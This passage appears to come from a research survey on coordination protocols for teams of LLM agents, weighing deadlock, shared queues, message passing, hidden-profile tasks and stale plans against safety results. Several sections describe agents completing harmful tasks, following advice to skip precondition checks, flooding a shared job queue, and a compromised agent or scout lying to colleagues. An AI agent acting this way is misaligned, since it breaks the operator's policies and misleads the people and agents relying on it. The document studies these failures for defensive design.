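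Ordinary tasks contain nothing that an agent ought to refuse, so they measure only whether the team can finish the work. A good division of labour can help a team complete a fraudulent form as well as a legitimate one. Across the nine browser configurations in the first table, success on ordinary tasks and completion of harmful tasks had a correlation of about 0.6. In coding, the correlation was close to zero. Nine configurations are too few for a precise estimate, but these results give no reason to treat success on ordinary tasks as a sign of safety.

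A protocol change can improve ordinary work with little loss of safety. When the browser mesh received shared memory, its success on ordinary tasks rose from 81% to 98%, while its completion of harmful tasks rose only from 7% to 8%. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, studied a trade-off between security and collaboration when an attacker controls one agent. A defence that makes agents suspicious of one another could make them collaborate less well, even if other changes to the protocol do not.

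*TAMAS* contains examples of both patterns. Among the AutoGen teams with GPT-4o, the central team had the highest safety score and was the best at ordinary work. With Mixtral 8x7B, it again had the highest safety score but was the worst at ordinary work. The desktop experiments of Hagag and colleagues add little on this point, because every GPT-4o team failed all the ordinary tasks.

### How far the sceptical argument goes

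Hagag and colleagues tested thirteen designs and mostly varied roles, topology and memory one at a time. A combination they didn't try, such as a chain in which every agent sees the original request, might have done well in all three environments, so their results don't rule out a universally safe protocol.

The experiments also left out most of what supporters of supervisors and external limits recommend. No configuration had a dedicated monitor, a filter or a program that checked actions against a policy. The planner in the star topology assigned work but had no instruction to check that the result was safe, so its failures are weak evidence about how a supervisor with that duty would perform. The experiments are better evidence against relying on a topology alone than against adding separate protections to it.

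The threat was also narrow. In the purchasing team, the closest equivalent is an employee who asks the agents to pay an invented supplier. A forged invoice that reaches an honest team through its normal work is a different threat, and *TAMAS* suggests that the safest protocol may differ too. A test has to include the attacks the company expects, and passing it doesn't show that the team is safe from others.

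Under contingency theory, too, the best protocol changes with the task, so a reversed ranking doesn't count against it. The dispute is over whether the theory can predict the ranking in advance. Hagag and colleagues didn't classify their tasks by interdependence and uncertainty, and nobody used the theory to predict the results before the teams ran. Attributing the chain's poor coding results to sequential work now would be an explanation after the fact.

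In a fairer test, supporters of the theory would rank the protocols for a new environment before anyone runs them. If their rankings were clearly better than chance across several environments and models, builders could use the theory to narrow down which protocols to test. Until then, a company that changes its model, its tools or how it divides the work has no good reason to assume that an earlier safety result still holds.

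## How interdependence between subtasks changes the risks

Interdependence is a promising way to predict which protocol will fail, because a builder can often see how the subtasks depend on one another before running the team. But the protocol partly determines how much interdependence there is. When Barres and colleagues label benchmark tasks, they count only links between different actors as interdependence, not links between the steps of one agent's own task. A cook who reads a recipe, fetches the ingredients and prepares the meal depends on nobody. If three people each take one of these steps, the same recipe has two hand-offs that can go wrong.

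### Gains in finance and losses in planning

Kim and colleagues measured how splitting work among agents affects performance in 260 configurations, which combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five ways of organising the work. They kept the prompts, tools and total computation the same, so a team couldn't score higher just by using more computation. Each agent in a team therefore had less computation available than an agent working alone.

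The single agent did everything itself. In the independent team, three agents worked without communicating, and the software joined their outputs without comparing them. In the central team, an orchestrator directed three agents, and in the decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. The hybrid team used an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

The results differed most between two benchmarks. In one, agents answered questions that an entry-level financial analyst might get. In the other, PlanCraft, they crafted objects in the game Minecraft. The table shows success rates and the failure ratios they imply (each team's failure rate divided by the single agent's).

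| Arrangement | Success, finance | Success, crafting | Failure ratio, finance | Failure ratio, crafting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 34.9% | 56.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | about 55% | 17.0% | 0.69 | 1.92 |
| Central | 63.1% | 28.2% | 0.57 | 1.66 |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 33.2% | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% | 0.61 | 1.51 |

Central coordination improved success on the financial questions by 80.8% relative to the single agent. These questions split easily into separate subtasks. One agent could read news about a merger while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

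Crafting success fell by 70% when agents worked independently. A single agent could make a stone wall in three actions: looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting the wall. The central team assigned the recipe look-up, the inventory check and the crafting to three different agents, although the look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages used up budget the agents needed for the task.

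Kim and colleagues also report how much each arrangement amplifies errors, measured from records of the agents' output. Compared with 1 for a single agent, the factor was 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent ones. However, they applied the same factors to all six benchmarks, so the factors can't show whether interdependence makes errors spread. The failure ratios are more useful here because they differ between benchmarks. Independent teams produced about a third fewer failures than a single agent in finance and nearly twice as many in crafting.

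Besides interdependence, the two benchmarks differ in how well the single agent did. It was already much better at crafting than at finance, which left teams less to improve. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds in about 45% of cases, and of all their findings, this one held up best under stricter statistical tests. But it can't fully explain the collapse in crafting, because a high starting level doesn't always lead to one. On a set of routine office tasks, the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and the three kinds of team that communicated all came within four points of that.

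### How well the scaling model predicts

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the 260 results to predict success from properties of the LLM, the task and the team. On configurations left out of the fitting, it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373) and picked the best arrangement 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice.

Those figures are less encouraging for a builder with a new task, because the held-back configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates are hard to predict on a benchmark the statistical model has never seen. They also tested the statistical model on three newer language models, using a web-search benchmark. It predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best, with a success rate of 56%. Hybrid teams succeeded in 39–44% of cases, and with each language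 model a central or decentralised team did better.

The statistical model is also weak evidence about interdependence, because none of its variables measure interdependence. Its only variables describing the task are the number of tools and the single agent's success rate. A simpler version using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36% of the variation, almost as much as the full 20-parameter version.

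Outside the model, Kim and colleagues score each benchmark for "domain complexity", which includes how strictly its steps must follow one another. Finance and crafting scored almost the same (0.407 and 0.419), but using teams greatly improved performance on finance and seriously reduced it on crafting. The score also depends partly on how much performance fell when teams attempted the benchmark, so even a closer match with the results would not have shown that the score can predict them. Kim and colleagues conclude that the effect of using teams depends on whether the work can be split into parallel parts. This is plausible, but they drew the conclusion after seeing the results.

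Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, define more precisely which work can be split. They draw a task as a graph in which each step is a point, and connect an earlier step to a later one if forgetting the earlier step would make the later action noticeably worse. A "bridge" is a connection whose removal would split the graph in two. For example, after a purchasing agent searches old contracts, the payment may depend on that search only through one account number, so a second agent could take over and would need only that number.

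In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, three general methods for dividing work scored 4–9 points below a single agent on command-line tasks and also did worse at building whole software projects. On research reports and everyday assignments, two of the three beat the single agent by 1–12 points. A fourth method, which Yuan and colleagues designed to split work only at predicted bridges, did even better on those two benchmarks and stayed within about two points of the single agent on the others.

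This result supports the general pattern with newer models, and the losses are much smaller than in crafting. But the true dependencies between subtasks are known only after a task is finished. A builder has to guess them in advance, and a wrong guess may leave an agent without a fact it needs.

### Separate searches and a shared program

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran two experiments that contrast separable work with interdependent work. In one, reported in its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual computer and could post to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were valid and new. An agent that missed a flaw didn't disrupt the other agents' searches.

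With the Mythos Preview model, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that models process). Agents working separately, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many per token, but it could search anywhere, and roughly half of its finds were outside the core code that the separate agents had to search. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so each method found flaws that the other missed. The experiment suggests that communication does little harm to separable work, but it is weaker evidence that communication caused the large gain.

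In the other experiment, between 10 and 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. They proposed changes to a shared program through pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them. Two changes to the same lines can conflict, and a change to one part of the game can break another part.

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, handled this badly. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but closed few of them. The share they merged fell steeply as teams grew. Many proposals conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

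Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but largely by avoiding one another's code. Anthropic measured code sharing by how much of the code in an agent's files others had written. The typical agent using these two models wrote nearly all the code in its files, which made reciprocal work look more like pooled work. Only agents using Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

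Having agents work in separate files prevents many conflicts, but it doesn't ensure that the parts work together. One agent might make a sword cost 50 coins while another limits players to 40, without either touching the other's file. A high merge rate would not reveal this problem. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

Some teams were told to form groups with fixed roles, such as programming and play-testing. In others, one agent was designated chief executive and the rest were told to take assignments from it. Neither instruction made much difference compared with telling the agents to form teams and work together. This is evidence against expecting a title to solve problems of interdependence, but it is a weak test of hierarchy because the instruction did not by itself give the chief executive sole power to merge code.

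### Deadlock with two agents and two resources

When agents need the same resources, they can block one another even though each acts sensibly. Suppose that a purchasing agent must lock two records before it pays an invoice, the shared budget and the supplier's file, so that nobody changes them in the meantime. Two agents want to pay different invoices from the same supplier:

1. Agent A locks the budget.
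2. Agent B locks the supplier's file.
3. A needs the supplier's file and waits for B to release it.
4. B needs the budget and waits for A to release it.

The agents are deadlocked because neither can finish, and neither will release its lock until it has finished. Requiring every agent to lock the budget before the supplier's file prevents this. B then has to wait at step 2 without holding either lock, so A can lock both records, make the payment and release them.

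Letting both agents give up and try again doesn't always resolve a deadlock, because they can release their locks at the same moment, repeat the same choices, and stay busy without making progress. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) calls this a livelock. Copies of one model are especially likely to repeat each other's choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

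*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on a classic version of the problem, the dining philosophers. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each step, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds or wait. If all five take their left forks first, none can eat.

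When the agents acted simultaneously without exchanging messages, deadlock occurred in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5, 70% with Grok 4.1, 77% with Llama 4 Maverick and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs, because they were less likely to make the same move at the same time. The models deadlocked this often although the prompt named the dining philosophers problem, which has had known solutions for decades.

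Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the protocol while keeping Gemini as the model.

| Protocol for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Runs with deadlock |
| --- | --- |
| Five agents act at once, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Agents remember the last three steps, no messages | 85% |
| Odd- and even-numbered agents start with opposite forks | 0% |
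| Agents sometimes wait before taking a fork | 0% |
| Agents must first predict their neighbours' actions | 5% |
| Agents act in turn, no messages | 0% |
| Ten agents act at once, no messages | 10% |

One round of messages may fail because agents announce their plans at the same time and cannot adjust to one another's plans before acting. Three rounds give them that chance but require four to five times as many model calls. The rule about which fork to take first adds almost no overhead and produced more meals than three rounds of messages. A fixed rule can therefore work better than discussion when the conflict is predictable.

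Each condition had only 20 or 30 runs, so even if none of 20 runs deadlocked, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%. The benchmark also records a deadlock as soon as agents hold all the forks and none has two, although an agent could still release its fork at the next step. So the recorded rates may include blockages that the agents could have resolved.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. Their results support a weaker claim. They tested most of the protocol changes only on Gemini, and the large differences between models under the same protocol show that the model matters too. Acting in turn ended deadlocks with GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama, but Claude still failed in 60% of runs and Grok in 25%. A schedule can stop agents from colliding without making them act, and the Claude agents mostly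 failed by waiting too often and running out of time.

Deadlock may be a bigger problem for LLM agents than for ordinary database programs, which usually hold a lock for milliseconds. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that an agent may hold one for minutes while it thinks, and that agents also read widely, so they may lock many records. The usual alternative is to work without locks and check for conflicts at the end, but a failed check can waste a long run of an agent's reasoning and tool use.

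### Separate jobs and a shared queue

Agents can depend on a shared resource even if none uses another's work. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that asked for access up to 30 times per second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

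A diagram of which agent passes work to which would show no connections between these jobs. Before treating the agents' work as separate, a builder also has to list the resources they share, such as a budget, a queue or a limit on how often they may contact a supplier. The agents don't always need to discuss how to share these resources. For example, the queue could enforce a quota that stops one agent from crowding out the others, even if none of them knew the others existed.

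### When a failure of coordination becomes unsafe

Most of the failures so far are performance failures, such as the crafting team not making the wall or the philosophers not eating. A purchasing team that deadlocks leaves an invoice unpaid and gets the same score as a team that never acts. The scaling study, the deadlock benchmark and Anthropic's three experiments on flaws, games and queues did not measure policy violations, so they can't establish which protocol is safer.

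But the same links between subtasks can also cause unsafe actions. Suppose the company tries to prevent deadlock by making every lock expire after five minutes. Agent A reads a balance of 50,000 dollars and spends six minutes checking an invoice for 28,000. Its lock expires, so agent B, which would otherwise have had to wait, reads the same balance and approves an invoice for 31,000. If the payment tool doesn't check the balance again, both payments go through and the company overspends, in violation of its policy.

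The payment tool's one-step balance check prevents this, so agents don't need a lock while they read and think, but an agent may have to redo its work if the money is gone.

Sequential work can be unsafe even when nothing is delayed. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study, splits a sales-tax decision into five steps, beginning with what kind of sale it is. It notes that an error at this first step can bias the later decisions about the country, the rate and any exemptions. All five answers may then be consistent with each other but wrong. A reviewer who checks only for consistency would miss the error, and the company could pay the wrong tax.

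Whether a stalled team is safe also depends on the setting. An unpaid invoice can usually wait a day, but a hospital's blocked oxygen order might not be able to. A flooded job queue is inefficient if only the agents use it, but could harm patients if it also carries requests for urgent medical tests.

### Comparing the results with the predictions

The two-by-two table derived from contingency theory predicts performance fairly well. It predicts that agents with separate work need little more than common rules. In finance, independent teams that did not communicate achieved about 70% of the central teams' gain over a single agent. The job-queue agents had separate work but no common rule, and they failed badly.

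For highly interdependent work with little uncertainty, the table's recommended protocol is a single record-keeper and a fixed order of actions. A single agent, which keeps all the information in one place, did best at crafting, and a rule for the order in which agents picked up forks prevented deadlock with little overhead. Crafting teams whose agents could message one another directly did better than those whose agents couldn't, as Thompson's theory would suggest.

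These matches are explanations after the fact, and they concern task success. They support using interdependence to decide whether to split work and to anticipate failures such as lost information or deadlock. They don't yet show that interdependence predicts which protocol will produce the fewest policy violations.

### An experiment on interdependence alone

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) came closest to varying interdependence alone. They had one to five agents work on sets of 20 programming subtasks. In the parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent; in the mixed version, 10 formed a chain; and in the serial version, 16 depended on one another. In one experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance so the agents didn't have to negotiate over them.

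They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the greatest possible gain in speed:

*S* = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*]

where *p* is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel and *n* is the number of agents. Five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if *p* is 0.9, but only 1.7 times as fast if it is 0.5 and 1.2 times if it is 0.2. The observed gains came in the predicted order, and teams gained almost nothing on serial work. On parallel work, they typically fell short of the limit. However, speed is not safety, and a team that pays a thief may do so very quickly.

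A safety version could use the purchasing team, with two specialists who each receive invoices worth 27,000 dollars. In the separate version, each has a budget of 25,000 dollars and must hold back invoices worth at least 2,000. In the shared version, they have 50,000 dollars between them and must together hold back invoices worth at least 4,000. The invoices, agents, tools and total budget are the same in both versions, but one specialist's approvals affect what the other may approve only in the shared version.

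Researchers would run both versions with specialists who work separately and with specialists who can message each other. If *V* is the share of runs that overspend, the theory predicts that this quantity will be negative:

[*V*(messages, shared) − *V*(no messages, shared)] − [*V*(messages, separate) − *V*(no messages, separate)]

Messages should reduce overspending more when the specialists share a budget than when they don't. A single agent should also try both versions, to check that they are equally difficult. Another version with a shared budget could show every specialist the total already approved. If that alone stopped the overspending, the cause would have been missing information, and messages would be only one way to supply it.

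The researchers would also need to count safe completions. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling simultaneous actions by agents, suggests also measuring how often agents conflict, how often they resolve those conflicts and how much work they waste.

The experiment would need far more runs than the deadlock benchmark had. Suppose specialists without messages overspend a shared budget in 20% of runs, and the rate is 10% in each of the other three conditions. Researchers would need about 340 runs of each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

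## How uncertainty decides whether sharing messages helps or harms

Two specialist agents may overspend a shared budget because neither knows what the other has approved. Galbraith's account of uncertainty implies that sharing this information should help. But messages can also be mistaken, deceptive or out of date. A builder therefore needs to know when messages from other agents make an agent safer and when they make it less safe.

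### An experiment that changes only the message

Comparing a team with a single agent can't show whether sharing messages helps or harms, because the two also differ in their roles and in what each agent can read. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu changed only the message that reached the executor. The other agents did their work once, and Zhu saved their final message. The executor then faced the same decision under three conditions: with the real message, with no message, and with a placebo in the same format that contained nothing useful.

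The executor could check a precondition and then act, act without checking, or do nothing. A program replayed its choice in both the harmless and the risky world. Zhu ran this with Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 Next and Nemotron 3 Super, using the same model for every agent in a team. In 48 pairs of worlds, the executor could already act safely. In another 12, it needed the real message to learn where to check the precondition.

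| Task and team | Measure | Real message | Placebo | No message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could already act safely, two agents | Violations | 31.7% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Could already act safely, two agents | Success in harmless world | 97.1% | 66.7% | 56.9% |
| Could already act safely, four agents | Violations | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Could already act safely, four agents | Success in harmless world | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |
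| Needed the lookup route | Violations | 0% | not reported | 10.0% |
| Needed the lookup route | Safe completion | 88.7% | 22.1% | 14.6% |

When the four-agent team's executor could already act safely, the real message raised violations by 20.3 percentage points compared with no message and by 16.4 points compared with the placebo. Most of the harm therefore came from the message's content rather than from receiving a message at all. When the executor needed the lookup route, the real message raised safe completion by 74.2 points and cut violations by 10.0 points. With a message that gave the wrong route, only one of 240 runs was completed safely.

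Withholding messages lowered success in the harmless world from 96.5% to 55.9%, even when the executor didn't need them. Some of the apparent safety therefore came from executors that did nothing.

In a follow-up, Zhu examined what the coordinator had recommended in 959 saved messages. When it recommended checking first, none of 713 executors broke the rule, compared with 39 when neutral text replaced the message. When it recommended acting directly, 218 of 219 broke the rule, compared with 21 with neutral text. Changing only the sender's displayed name made almost no difference. Messages were dangerous in these tasks when they gave bad advice, because executors nearly always followed it.

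This also explains much of the difference between models. Sonnet 5 never recommended acting directly in 240 cases, and its messages added no violations. Qwen3 Next recommended it in 78 of 240 cases, and its messages raised the violation rate by 31.7 points. But each model received its own advice, so the experiment can't show whether a Sonnet executor would have resisted bad advice from Qwen.

A single agent with the same number of model calls had much better results than the four-agent team, breaking the rule in 0.7% of cases and succeeding in 93.2% of harmless ones. However, the single agent never received a recommendation from a coordinator, so the comparison doesn't show that it would handle bad advice any better.

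Zhu also tested two safeguard instructions on 192 of the saved messages. Telling the executor to treat recommendations as evidence without authority cut violations by 9.4 points, but also cut success in the harmless world by 17.7. Telling it to check preconditions before choosing an action cut each by 8.9 points. Replacing the message with neutral text reduced violations about twice as much as either instruction.

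The evidence for these results is limited. Zhu, the only author, designed the two kinds of task to contrast with each other, and no independent reviewer checked whether they were realistic. The executor took one action from a short list and couldn't ask a question or react to what it found. The 240 runs for the lookup tasks came from only 12 task pairs, which Zhu repeated with each model. Zhu also designed the follow-up and the safeguards after seeing earlier results. The experiments still show that the same channel can have opposite effects on safety, but their percentages don't estimate how often deployed teams break rules.

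### How often a team must need the message

Suppose a company has to choose between always delivering such messages and never delivering them. Let *q* be the share of tasks in which the executor needs the message to act safely. The calculation has to compare delivery with the same alternative in both kinds of task. For the lookup tasks, Zhu reports violations only with the real message and with no message, so the placebo's 5.0% has no place in it. The expected violation rates are:

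*V*(always deliver) = 0.214(1 − *q*) + 0 × *q*

*V*(never deliver) = 0.010(1 − *q*) + 0.100*q*

Delivery gives the lower rate when 0.204(1 − *q*) < 0.100*q*, which means that

*q* > 0.204 / 0.304 ≈ 0.67

So always delivering the message reduces violations only if the executor needs it in more than about two-thirds of tasks. The threshold could be as low as 53% or as high as 83% if both effects lay at the far ends of Zhu's 95% confidence intervals.

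Counting only violations makes withholding the message look better than most companies would find it. If 50 of 100 tasks need the message, delivering it leads to about 11 violations and withholding it leads to between five and six. But the team safely completes about 44 of those 50 tasks with the message and only seven without it.

Delivering the message can produce more safe completions even when few tasks need it. In the follow-up, where the executor could already act safely, it did so in 73.2% of cases with the original message and 63.2% with neutral text. On these averages, delivery gives more safe completions whatever the value of *q*. When *q* is low, though, delivery also greatly increases unsafe action. With the original message, 254 fewer of the 959 executors did nothing, but 158 more acted without checking and only 96 more checked first.

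The effect also varies between models. With Qwen3 Next, the original messages lowered safe completion by 10.4 points in tasks that didn't need them. If its gain in the lookup tasks matched the four-model average of 66.7 points over the placebo, delivering the messages would increase safe completions once *q* exceeded about 13%. The same calculation for Llama 4 Maverick, whose messages lowered safe completion by 6.7 points, gives about 9%.

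A company might do better than either fixed policy by passing on lookup routes and advice to check first, while removing advice to act directly. Zhu similarly suggests separating information from authority, but didn't test such a filter. The filter would have to recognise risky advice, which is harder when the advice isn't chosen from a list of three actions.

### When the group has the facts but doesn't use them

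Agents that can message each other may still not send what their colleagues need. Researchers study this with hidden-profile tasks, which come from social psychology. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes these as tasks where the facts every member knows favour the wrong option, but the facts only individual members know, once combined, support the right one. Giving a single agent all the facts shows how well the model can reason when it doesn't depend on other agents to share them.

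Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed two options and then voted. The choices involved hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 runs per model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the right option in about 85% of runs, compared with only 17–36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Most of the groups would have done better by choosing at random, because the discussion started from evidence that favored the wrong option.

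People have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found human groups talked much more about shared facts than unshared ones. It also warns that adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the purchasing team, both specialists could spend a long time agreeing that a letter about new bank details looks professional, while nobody reads the old contract with the supplier's phone number.

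The best-supported remedy is to give one agent all the relevant facts before it decides, as in Anthropic's single-agent comparison. When that isn't possible, a protocol could require each agent to list the facts that only it has before any agent makes a recommendation. Anthropic didn't test this rule, and an agent may not know which of its facts the others lack.

Facts can also get lost between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or altered messages in more than 29,000 runs on web, software and office tasks. Among failures with complete records, the agents always noticed at once when an entire piece of evidence failed to arrive, but 76.2% of the failures where only part of it arrived gave no immediate warning, because the remaining text still looked like a normal message.

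Sending the evidence by two routes helped a great deal. In one team, the worker sent its findings both to a verifier and directly to the agent that made the final decision. This team succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, while a chain and a supervised team each succeeded in about 3%. Some tasks required the right evidence as well as the right answer, so 3% is not the share of correct answers. The advantage almost disappeared when the fault occurred before the worker produced its findings, because both routes then lacked the same information.

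Checking for missing evidence and asking for it again also worked, but only if the second delivery was sound. In one test, the chain recovered in all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, and in none when it also affected the replacement. A protocol therefore needs a way to detect gaps and a separate route to the source. Zhou and colleagues measured completed tasks, so their results don't show whether the same features would reduce policy violations.

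### When a source may be wrong or dishonest

Anthropic tested the opposite weakness by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout described part of the situation, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about details relevant to the decisions. Nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable, but it could identify the liar by noticing contradictions with the other scouts' reports.

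As the scout lied more often, Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62% accuracy on the route decisions, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to what an agent could have achieved if it had known who was lying.

Agents can do badly in the two experiments by making opposite errors. An agent that sides with the majority is fairly safe from a single liar but ignores the one colleague with the decisive fact, while an agent that believes any dissenter believes both. Anthropic concludes that raising or lowering an agent's general level of trust would fix one problem but worsen the other. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which suggests that an agent can do reasonably well on both if it judges each report separately.

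How much an agent should trust a report also depends on what it will do with the report. Suppose one specialist in the purchasing team disagrees with everyone else about a new bank account. The invoice is for 31,000 dollars, and holding it for a day costs 100 dollars. Let *r* be the probability that the lone specialist is right.

- If it claims that the account is false, holding the payment is the cheaper choice when 31,000*r* > 100(1 − *r*), or when *r* is above about 0.3%.
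- If it claims that the account is genuine, paying is the cheaper choice only when 100*r* > 31,000(1 − *r*), or when *r* is above about 99.7%.

The same colleague should therefore be able to stop a payment but not release one. But an attacker who controls one agent could then hold up every invoice, so the company would need to investigate repeated objections.

Estimating *r* may be the easier part for a capable model. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash could pick the most reliable of four peers from past exchanges more than 85% of the time, even on difficult questions. Small Qwen models did so 40–52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

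Acting on the estimate is a separate skill from making it. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The prompts included the costs and how the partners behaved, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other models did so in 56.5–81.5%.

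Models often checked when they shouldn't have. A check is worthwhile only if the better decisions it allows are expected to save more than it costs. In one scenario, six of the seven models chose a check that cost 0.30 and saved 0.046 on average. Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 of 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to check. Models also skipped useful checks, so an instruction to check more, or less, wouldn't correct both errors. A protocol can make part of this decision in advance by specifying which claims need a check, such as any change of bank account.

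### Corrupted messages in a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, each hunter can go after a stag, which takes several people to catch, or a hare, which anyone can catch alone. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who goes after it without enough help gets nothing, so the best choice depends on whether the hunters can rely on one another.

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, had groups of LLM agents play a stag hunt for up to four rounds, using seven models. In the main version, five agents chose in turn and could read the earlier choices. Agents who chose the stag earned 4 points each if at least three did so, and nothing otherwise. Agents who chose the hare always earned 2. An agent maximizing its expected points should choose the stag when 4*P* ≥ 2, where *P* is the probability that at least two of the other four will also choose it.

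The researchers corrupted one to four of the agents. A program reversed each corrupted agent's choice, both in the record the other agents read and in the game itself. If a corrupted agent chose the stag, the others read that it had chosen the hare, with an invented reason, and the game counted it as hunting the hare.

| Corrupted agents | Hunts that succeed on the agents' original choices | Hunts that succeed after the reversals |
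| --- | --- | --- |
| One of five | 97% | 97% |
| Four of five | 78% | 12% |

Most of the drop in the last column comes directly from the reversed choices, not from a loss of trust. If all five agents choose the stag and the program reverses three of them, only two are left hunting it. Similarly, an attacker who controls enough signers can defeat a payment rule, however careful the honest signers are.

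Honest agents chose the stag less often as corruption increased, and their choices tended to follow the public record. But they didn't adapt enough to protect themselves. With four corrupted agents, honest agents earned an average of 1.44 points, whereas always choosing the hare would have guaranteed them 2.

Liu and colleagues, unlike Zhu, never changed the messages while leaving the actions alone, so their study can't show how much harm the false record caused by itself. The main version also had no matching games without corruption. The study is better evidence for keeping reports and actions separate. If a false report can't also change what another agent does, for example because a payment tool accepts only genuine signatures, the honest agents have only the misinformation to deal with. How LLM agents would perform in this game with that separation remains untested.

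### When a true message goes out of date

A message can be accurate when an agent sends it and wrong by the time the executor acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) treats the interval between checking something and relying on it as a security weakness, because an attacker can change the facts in between. The payment tool's one-step balance check removes this interval for the budget, but an outdated plan is harder to notice.

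Suppose a specialist recommends paying for ten printers, and the purchasing manager then cuts the order to eight. The executor may have the new order and the latest recommendation, yet still pay for ten, because the specialist made that recommendation from the old order. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, propose storing with each plan the exact version of every input behind it. Before the action, a program checks for each input *x* that

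*F*(*x*) = *H*(*x*)

where *F*(*x*) is the version the plan used and *H*(*x*) is the current one. If they differ, the program asks for one new plan and blocks the action if that doesn't resolve the problem.

A test of this used 30 runs of a five-agent team that handled reservations, orders and software releases. The requirements changed once, after planning. An executor that only checked that it had the latest information acted on the outdated plan in all 30 runs. With the check on the plan's inputs, the team completed all 30 runs correctly.

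This is strong evidence that the check works under favourable conditions. Developers have to list every input that matters, because the program won't detect a change to one they left out. The check also relies on honest record-keepers. If a thief can alter the supplier's file, a new plan based on the false account will pass, so keeping plans current doesn't protect against unreliable sources.

In other cases, the update has to reach the team. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) simulated three agents whose task could change from repairing equipment to delivering supplies. Some agents received notice of the change late, and some notices were forged. The first tests used simple scripted policies without a language model, with six versions of each situation.

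| Scripted policy | Completed when the task really changed | Completed when the notice was forged | Completed across all situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept and pass on verified notices only | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 36 |
| Accept and pass on every notice | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 18 of 36 |
| Accept verified notices but tell nobody | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 36 |
| Acknowledge notices but change nothing | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 36 |

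Accepting every notice failed when some were forged, and sharing none failed when the task changed. Checking each notice's source let the team share real updates without spreading false ones. But the simulation labeled every notice reliably, and a real purchasing team would need another way to get those labels, such as signatures.

The last two policies completed the same number of cases for different reasons. When agents told nobody, their colleagues took 375 steps of outdated work because they hadn't heard about the change. When agents only acknowledged notices, they took 89 such steps after receiving the news. More messages would help under the first policy but not the second, where the protocol has to make agents act on what they already know. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, similarly found that language models could recognise that a memory was outdated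 without applying the update.

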